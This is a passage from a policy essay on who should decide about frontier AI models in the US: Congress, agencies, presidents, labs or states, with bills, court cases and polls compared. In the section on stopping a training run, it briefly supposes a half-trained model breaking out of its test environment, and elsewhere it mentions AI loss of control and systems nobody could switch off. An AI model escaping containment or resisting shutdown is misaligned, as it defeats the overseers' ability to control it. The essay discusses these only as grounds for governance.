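Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on it in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. How much power the government would have and who would run the tests were still in dispute. The senators had not published a text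 by September 14, and Cruz had canceled a committee session on the subject before the August recess.

If the final text lets officials block whatever they judge "unsafe" without defining the word, it will have the same weakness as the imaginary Unacceptable Risk Act. Courts could perhaps infer part of the definition from the duty to prevent catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a release. The lab would have to publish the findings and its response, and would then make its own decision. If the center missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without penalty.

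Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She thinks publicity and later liability would be enough for most risks but not the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic. She points out that the deadline would matter most when the center was overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The Great American AI Act draft would give the center roughly $100 million a year, and Khan expects salaries to be a bigger problem than computing power.

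OpenAI's reason for not giving the government a veto deserves some weight, because a government that can block models can use that power to favor companies it likes. But a lab determined to release a model would lose very little under this plan.

The proposals also differ on who defines the danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have security, energy and health agencies rank AI hazards within six months, following the example of nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Examiners inside the labs would then check the required safeguards. Agencies probably know enough to sort models into levels, but deciding that the highest level should stay off the market is a different kind of judgment. FRONTIER makes that judgment more explicit by writing the harms into the statute.

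### Amodei's three versions

Dario Amodei of Anthropic changed his proposals during the year. In June he backed an aviation-style system under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Khan calls this "a sharply different answer" from OpenAI's.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), it would let the government block a launch that risked harm on the same scale as the harms FRONTIER covers, and from similar causes. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Congress runs that risk whenever it replaces several vague powers with one narrow power.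 The change may still be right, but only if the narrow power is strong enough to use.

In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

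The waiting period would regulate internal use, which labs now decide alone. Legislators could set the number of days without any technical knowledge, but someone would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last. Every American lab would lose the same time, so a careful lab would have less reason to fear its domestic rivals, though foreign labs would not have to wait.

A power to block training is harder to write into a statute than a power to block a release. Officials would have predictions instead of test results because the model would not exist yet, and a court would have little evidence with which to check those predictions. If Congress grants that power, it should define the grounds more specifically than it would need to for a release. Amodei runs Anthropic, which the law would cover, and his rivals may suspect that the law's details suit his company. Legislators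 can use his knowledge without adopting his draft.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Decision covered | Who decides | Standard | Timing | Courts and Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Release and internal use | The lab | Thresholds in its own published framework | No approval needed | Congress must renew the override of state law after three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspending development, deployment or internal use | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Court review of final orders; Congress gets each order within three days and alone can widen coverage |
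| AI Kill Switch Act | Slowing or shutting down a model | Homeland Security secretary | Loss of control, or unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage | After an incident | A separate Moran bill would have Commerce notify Congress of the worst incidents within 48 hours |
| Senate draft | Blocking a release | Federal government | Judged unsafe | Under negotiation | The lab can sue in federal court |
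| OpenAI's blueprint | Release after a mandatory test | The lab | Its own judgment, with the test results public | The lab may release if the test is late | No government order for a court to review |

### How Congress can keep some control

Every bill that lets an official stop a model leaves the decision about each model to the executive branch. That is sensible, because Congress could not vote on every model. Congress still has several ways to supervise the official afterwards.

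Reports are the least burdensome form of oversight. FRONTIER would require the secretary to send four congressional committees a copy of every emergency order and its basis within three days, and a summary twice a year. Members would no longer have to write letters asking what happened, as they did in June. But a report doesn't stop anything, and it helps only if somebody in Congress reads it and has the votes to act.

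An expiry date is stronger because the power ends unless both houses agree to keep it, whereas a permanent power lasts until both agree to remove it. FRONTIER's orders expire, but the secretary can renew them alone, and the power to issue them never expires. Congress could set that power to expire after, say, four years and see how officials had used it before voting again. But a useful law may lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend a security program for chemical plants, but one senator blocked quick passage and the program ended.

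Fast-track votes reduce that kind of delay. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send their final rules to Congress. For a limited time, a simple majority in each house can then pass a resolution canceling a rule, and senators cannot filibuster it. But the president must sign the resolution, and few presidents want to cancel their own officials' work, so Congress has mostly used the act against rules left over from the previous administration. The act also excludes decisions about a particular company, so it would cover Commerce's rules on licensing verifiers but probably not an order against one lab's model.

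The REINS Act, which has passed the House several times but never become law, would stop major rules from taking effect by default. Both houses would first have to pass a resolution approving the rule, and the president would have to sign it. This process would suit a rare and important choice, such as setting a new danger threshold, but would work very badly for technical tests that change quickly.

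### Why Congress cannot simply overrule an agency

The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) is an obstacle to a more tempting design, in which Congress would delegate the power to block models but could cancel any block by a vote of one or both houses. Congress had put clauses like this, called legislative vetoes, in nearly 200 laws before the Court ruled against them.

Jagdish Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge, acting for the attorney general, let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to reverse such a decision. In 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

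The Court held the veto unconstitutional by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, since Chadha could stay before the vote and had to leave after it. That made the vote an act of lawmaking, and under Article I a law must pass both houses and go to the president. Two weeks later, the Court also rejected legislative vetoes that required votes in both houses but left out the president.

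Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to write impossibly specific laws or hand its lawmaking to the executive. He had a point about the practical effect, because the legislative veto had let Congress grant broad powers while keeping a quick way to correct their use.

A congressional override in an AI law would therefore need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to defeat his veto. This makes it nearly useless against a president who wants the block, because he will veto the override. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell well short of the votes to defeat the veto. If the president opposes the block, he will rarely need Congress's help to reverse it, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can fire the officials who issue it.

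Including a forbidden veto could backfire. In Chadha's case, the Court struck out the veto but left the attorney general's power in place. If legislators accept a broad power over AI only because they can veto its use, that power might likewise survive without the veto.

They could get closer to what they want by adding an expiry date. An emergency order might last 180 days and then lapse unless Congress extended it by law, with a guaranteed vote in both houses. The secretary could act within hours, but a long ban would need the support of elected legislators. A harmful model could return if Congress failed to vote in time, so this design is safest for models that a lab can withdraw again.

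### What the states have decided

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before releasing a frontier model, describing the model's abilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The developer must tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, and the law protects employees who report dangers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

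New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois passed its own law in 2026. All three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and none gives an official the power to approve a release.

Two of these legislatures had voted for stricter bills. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The RAISE Act contained a comparable ban when New York's legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal before the bill became law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest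 proposals failed and modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The votes in California and New York show that elected legislators have been willing to vote on how much danger is too much, at least in general terms.

### Should federal law replace state law?

When Congress preempts state law, it overrides state rules on a subject. The sponsors of FRONTIER want a "single, clear national standard", as one of them promised developers, instead of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). A lab does not build a separate model for each state, so it has to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere or withdraw from that state.

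There is also a democratic case for preemption. A strict California law would in practice determine which models people in Ohio could use, even though they cannot vote for California legislators. Congress represents both states, and problems such as epidemics cross state lines.

For now, though, the burden of the patchwork looks modest because the three laws are so alike. OpenAI proposes copying their common parts into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would have had less to copy if it had stopped the states earlier. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states also kept regulating after Trump warned them not to. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so properly displacing these rules takes a vote of Congress. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will also matter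 elsewhere in the country and abroad.

The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws specifically regulating a model's development, but only for three years. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the act would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

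FRONTIER's preemption is narrower. It covers transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but leaves states free to protect children, apply general laws and control their own use of AI. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties. But it has no end date. Narrow preemption with an end date would be better than either version, because Congress would have to revisit the subject and could see what the states had lost.

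It is unclear how much control over model releases FRONTIER would leave to states. A state could not require a lab to obtain a certificate or other approval concerning catastrophic risk. It might still be able to ban the release of a model with a specified ability, because such a ban is not clearly a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. Labs would surely argue otherwise, and Congress could settle the question now with one sentence in the bill.

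### Removing state rules without replacing them

Khan warns that Congress could preempt working state laws before federal tests and auditors exist. FRONTIER has some of this problem because its override of state law has no delay, while its duty to publish a safety framework begins a year after enactment and the department has 180 days to set up incident reporting. Labs might therefore spend months under neither set of rules. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that its existing law is not new, but that would mean a lawsuit over a problem the drafters could easily avoid.

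A broader override of state law with no federal rule to replace it would have a much larger effect. Congress deliberately did this in 1978, when it began ending federal control of airline fares and barred states from setting their own so that airlines would compete. Passengers who disliked a fare could often choose another airline, but someone whose hospital is attacked by a stranger using an AI model has no such choice.

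If Congress overrode state AI laws and set no standard, the decision would return to the labs, and no state could legislate otherwise. The public would also lose the reports and employee protections that now reveal some of what labs do. Congress would need that information to write a better law later. The White House could still press labs informally, so preemption would not guarantee them the freedom its supporters promise.

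Congress could avoid most of this by preempting each state duty only while an equivalent federal duty is in force. If the federal duty expired, the state duty would revive. ARI already accepts preemption that is narrow and conditional.

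## How can one tell which decisions need a legislature's vote?

A law on frontier models could satisfy every doctrine American courts apply and still give a decision to the wrong people. Judges check whether Congress supplied some guidance and spoke clearly, but not whether Congress should have made the choice itself, which is a question about democracy more than law.

### An equal say

Some people would accept a small risk of an epidemic to get new medicines sooner, and others would not. Neither side can prove the other wrong. Whatever the country decides, many people will live under a rule they think is mistaken, and they could fairly ask why somebody else got to choose it.

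Legislators have a decent justification for deciding on everyone's behalf because everyone could vote for them, each vote counted equally, and they decide by majority among themselves. Commerce Department officials and lab chief executives lack this justification, however wisely they choose.

The argument for a legislature's vote is much weaker on technical questions. If people disagree about whether a test measures hacking ability accurately, they need a better tester, which a vote won't help them find.

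Legislators also have to disagree in public, where opponents of a bill can explain their objections and propose amendments. If anyone in the White House argued against holding back GPT-5.6, the public never heard about it.

Congress falls well short of representing people equally, since California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of senators. Still, it should be compared with the labs and agencies that might decide instead, and nobody outside a lab gets a vote on what its board does.

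### Taking the blame

Legislators often prefer to avoid hard votes. Schoenbrod (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, argues that delegation lets them promise something popular and leave an agency to announce what it will cost. Afterwards they can privately lobby the agency both for constituents who want more regulation and for those who want less, since nobody records those conversations the way Congress records votes.

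Schoenbrod's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which passed almost unanimously. Most of it told the EPA to make the air healthy without specifying what any factory had to do. But Congress itself ordered a 90 percent cut in three pollutants from new cars, and that was one of the few provisions members fought over. He thinks such fights are valuable because newspapers report them and voters find out who chose what.

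A bill against "unacceptable" AI risks would probably pass as easily as a bill for clean air. But legislators would have to take a side on a bill that kept a model off the market because it could hack into hospitals, even though it could also speed up cancer research.

### The case for letting officials decide

The law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in *Prodelegation: Why Administrators Should Make Political Decisions* (1985) that voters choose a president partly for the direction he promises, and that broad statutes let his administration follow it without waiting for a new law. In a later book that Schoenbrod quotes at length, Mashaw also doubted that precise statutes tell voters much, because hardly anyone reads them and people can judge a member of Congress well enough by whether she is generally pro-labor or pro-business.

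Schoenbrod replies that a president answers for wars, the economy and everything else, so a single regulation will rarely affect his reelection. A House member has more to fear from a single vote, because if it moves 5 percent of the electorate from her to her opponent, the gap between them changes by 10 points.

Mashaw's argument fits AI better than it fits most regulation. The White House dealt with the labs openly enough in 2026 that voters who disliked the results knew whom to blame. But they knew much less about the White House's reasons, and a president in his second term does not face another election.

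Relying on presidents also poses a statistical problem. Stephenson (2008) disputes the usual view that more presidential control makes an agency more faithful to the majority. Suppose the typical voter's preferred strictness on AI is 0, and presidents of the two parties alternate between +10 and −10. Under full presidential control, policy is right on average but always 10 points away from what the typical voter wants. If civil servants who always favor +4 have half the influence, policy alternates between +7 and −3, and the average error falls to 5, even though the civil servants are unelected and biased.

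Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has had few ways to give officials that kind of independence. A specific statute can also keep policy steady, because it stays in force when the presidency changes hands. Stephenson's point therefore now gives some support to legislative decisions, though he did not use it that way.

Another good argument for delegating to agencies is that their decisions may well be better reasoned than a legislature's vote. Congress can pass a law without explaining it, as Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016) points out, while an agency writing a rule must normally announce it, take comments, assemble evidence and respond to serious criticism. But this argument supports delegation only when the agency follows those procedures, and export letters and phone calls to labs skip them.

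### How fast can Congress move?

The most common objection to a vote of Congress is that AI moves too quickly. The dates support part of it.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's release, June 2026 | Commerce's export letter | 3 days |
| GPT-5.6's limited preview, June 2026 | White House approval of a broad release | 12 days |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6's limited preview, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 to 3 months |
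| President Biden's request for a law to stop a rail strike, 2022 | His signature | 4 days |
| A ruling that an agency could not run the do-not-call list, 2003 | A law saying that it could | 6 days |
| The September 11 attacks, 2001 | A law authorizing military force | 7 days |
| The Treasury's plan to rescue the banks, 2008 | A law adopting a version of it | 13 days |

No legislature could sensibly have decided within three days whether to recall Fable 5, so an official has to be able to act first. But Congress has had enough time between generations of models to pass a short law, if it wanted to.

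Congress usually doesn't act quickly. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay on governing AI under uncertainty. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the Senate when Commerce issued its order against Anthropic and when that order ended. The fast laws in the table dealt with obvious emergencies or with telemarketers, who have few defenders.

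Laws passed quickly can also be bad. Presidents were still citing the 2001 authorization for the use of military force two decades later, against groups that did not exist when Congress voted. Congress would do better to write its emergency rules for AI before an emergency.

Agencies can be slow too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that the EPA took three years to change one limit on fine particles in the air and had to process 700,000 comments. Schoenbrod complains that the agency was years late in protecting children from leaded gasoline, and is convinced that Congress would have acted sooner if it could not have delegated the job, though that last claim is hard to prove. Still, the need for speed mainly supports emergency orders, and is a much weaker reason to delegate the rules that those orders enforce.

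### Whom does the public want to decide?

Americans want somebody to oversee AI but disagree about who. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28 percent said the tech industry should oversee it, 26 percent chose state governments, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The margin of error was 3 points, so the leading three are practically tied.

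In March and April 2025, RAND, a research organization, asked 2,000 adults about increasingly capable AI systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that the most popular single answer was "none of the above". They interpret this as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant it literally. More than half of those who picked one of the options for governing AI chose a multinational or public-private partnership. The list offered "the U.S. government" as one item, so the survey cannot show whether people would prefer Congress or the president.

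Measured support for Congress depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 84 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. They only had to agree or disagree, without choosing between Congress and anyone else, so the result doesn't show that support for Congress is far higher than Fox found.

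Confidence in the government also depends on who runs it. In February 2026, 67 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The presidency had changed parties since 2024, and over that period the figure rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. About half the country would probably always oppose a regulator whose rules depend on the president.

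None of these polls covered particular decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights. They give Congress no special mandate, but they give even less support to the present arrangement, in which the president and the labs make most of the decisions.

### Building capacity before making rules

Winter and Bullock would postpone many of these choices. Under their proposal, radical optionality, governments would avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to write good ones later. Labs would report their safety tests and security measures to the government, which would hire many more technical experts and protect employees who disclose dangers. Winter and Bullock think almost any realistic spending of this kind is worthwhile, even if there is a 95 percent chance it achieves nothing, because AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

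Winter and Bullock give a good example of how early rules can go wrong. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. They also favor rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

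One worry is that an agency with new tools will look for excuses to use them. The paper answers that most of its proposals collect information and give officials little power over anyone. It also deliberately omits a recommendation for broader emergency powers, partly because of how the Defense Department had treated Anthropic.

The plan is a sensible list of things for Congress to do this year, but it does not remove the need to say who decides. Within ten weeks of its publication on April 20, 2026, the executive branch had forced one lab to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a third. Without rules from Congress, the president decided how to use the government's options. Waiting also does not preserve any options for controlling model weights that a lab has already published. Someone must decide when to stop waiting, and Congress could do so in advance by voting on which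 event triggers stricter rules.

### Five questions

The arguments for and against delegation suggest five questions to ask about any decision on a frontier model.

1. Does it settle a conflict of values, or apply a settlement that already exists? Choosing how much risk of an epidemic to accept is a conflict of values. Checking whether a model exceeds that risk applies the answer. Most official decisions contain some of both, so this is a matter of degree.

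2. Does it shift rights or power? German judges leave decisions that deeply affect basic rights to parliament, and Paul Tucker would keep unelected officials from materially shifting political power. Cost alone, the most obvious sign of a major question in American law, matters less here.

3. Can anyone undo it? Legislators can correct an agency's mistake later only if the mistake is still correctable.

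4. Can legislators write down an aim that outsiders can check? If they can, an agency can pursue it and the public can see whether it succeeds. If they can't, delegating the work means delegating the choice of aim as well.

5. Does delay cost more than error? If so, someone must be able to act before a vote, though not necessarily for long.

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, legislators should vote on the rule, but not necessarily on every model. If they can state a checkable aim, an agency can apply it case by case. Otherwise, they should keep the decision or make the agency come back to them for renewal. Where a mistake would be permanent, the statute should also specify what happens when the evidence is unclear.

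The answers below are judgments, and none of these writers has endorsed them.

| Decision | Conflict of values? | Shifts rights or power? | Can anyone undo it? | Checkable aim? | Delay worse than error? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Yes, if government wants to stop it | Yes, if the stop is long | Mostly | Rarely | Sometimes | The lab, unless a statute gives grounds to stop it |
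| Using it inside the lab | Somewhat | Increasingly | Usually | For security and reporting | Rarely | The lab, with duties set by statute |
| Choosing partners | Somewhat | Yes | Access, but not the head start | Yes | Often | The lab, with published criteria |
| Public release | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, if the weights stay closed | Yes, for named harms | Varies | An agency, under limits Congress votes on |
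| Publishing weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for named harms | No | An agency, under a stricter limit Congress votes on |
| Danger threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the tests, not the level | No | Congress for the level, an agency for the tests |
| Recall | Little, once a threshold exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An agency at first, with quick court review |
| Weapons and surveillance | Yes | Yes | Often not | Partly | Sometimes, in war | Congress |
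| Public power for AI | Yes | Yes | With difficulty | Sometimes | Rarely | Congress, for each kind of power |

The threshold matters most because, once Congress has voted on it, deciding on a release or recall is mostly a matter of applying it. The answer for internal use is the most likely to change. A lab whose models do much of its research could get far ahead of everyone else without releasing anything, and reporting duties might then be too weak.

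The table also applies only if the lab chooses its own partners. If officials choose them, as they reportedly did for GPT-5.6, the government is giving some companies an advantage over others, and Congress should vote on the criteria for choosing them.

### Stopping a training run

An agency should have the power to order a short halt to a training run when something has already gone wrong, for instance when a half-trained model has broken out of its test environment or thieves are copying its weights. An official can establish these facts, and a judge can check them. Waiting could be disastrous, and a lab that has saved its progress can resume later.

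The decision is harder when nothing has gone wrong but officials expect the finished model to be too dangerous. Suppose a 60-day halt costs $2 billion, and the training run might otherwise lead to a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the halt prevents an expected loss of $10 billion and is clearly worthwhile, but at one in 10,000 it prevents only $1 billion, less than it costs. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart by testing an unfinished model.

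The official would therefore be acting mostly on her own attitude to risk, so Congress has reason to say in the statute how cautious she should be and which warning signs justify a halt, such as an earlier version of the model showing a dangerous ability on a specified test. With those instructions, an agency could reasonably decide about a single run.

By the five questions, a long or industry-wide halt needs a legislature's vote. It would set the pace of AI development, a decision that has large effects on who gains and who loses and no aim that can be checked.

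The best objection is that Congress might fail to act on a real danger, perhaps because the evidence is secret or the labs lobby hard. If an emergency halt lapses unless Congress extends it, a blocked vote would let the training run resume. That risk is tolerable when the danger comes from release, since an agency could still keep the finished model off the market. It is much less tolerable when the danger comes from using the model inside the lab. In that case, Congress could let the agency renew the halt once, based on specific findings, and require a vote for any further extension.

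The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary alone keep renewing a suspension of a model's development. After a year of renewals, the secretary would be setting the pace of one lab's research, and elected legislators should have to approve that.

### Giving AI systems public authority

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo. Few people would want Congress to vote on each one. Computers have long calculated taxes and benefits without any discretion, using formulas that officials gave them. But a frontier model exercises discretion when it judges whether someone's pain prevents her from working, even if an official signs the decision letter.

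There are good reasons to let an AI system decide. Algorithms may do better than biased or inattentive judges when setting bail, as Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, and an algorithm is often easier to correct than a person. Someone who has waited a year for a disability ruling might gladly accept a machine's answer today. Caputo compares AI systems with expert agencies, which also know more than the people who supervise them. He suggests safeguards similar to those for agencies, including limited grants of power, stated reasons and public participation.

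The comparison fails on responsibility. Congress can question an agency head under oath and the president can fire her, but neither would mean anything to a model. Legislators who already blame agencies for hard choices would have another way to avoid responsibility, because the agency could blame the model and the developer could blame the agency's instructions.

A human signature alone is a weak safeguard, because an official who has two minutes per case and no access to the evidence will approve nearly everything. A statute should require that the official have the time, information and authority to reverse the result. If an agency wants to make a kind of decision without such an official, Congress should have to approve that kind of decision by name.

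Congress might let a model approve benefit claims alone but require a human to decide any refusal. Wrong approvals would cost taxpayers money, but someone who is wrongly refused can lose her home.

If an agency replaces one model with another, thousands of borderline claims may be decided differently even though nobody has changed a rule. A lab's ordinary software update could therefore change public policy. In his 2026 article, Caputo proposes that a sufficiently important change of model should go through the same procedure as a change to the rule itself.

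Decisions about AI that can use force need the strictest treatment. Caputo suggests that humans may need to design the rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely supervise their design. Winter and Bullock propose that legislators forbid officials to use AI systems that might carry out illegal orders. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse such orders, and the public would lose that protection if a government replaced them with obedient machines. Congress should vote on such a ban before the machines are in service, because a president who already commands them would have little reason to sign it.

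Even by a vote, Congress should not give an AI system public power that a later Congress could not take back. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can hire new ones, though slowly and at some expense. But if a system controlled the courts, the police or the conduct of elections, and nobody could switch it off, later voters would have lost the equal say that justified the original vote.
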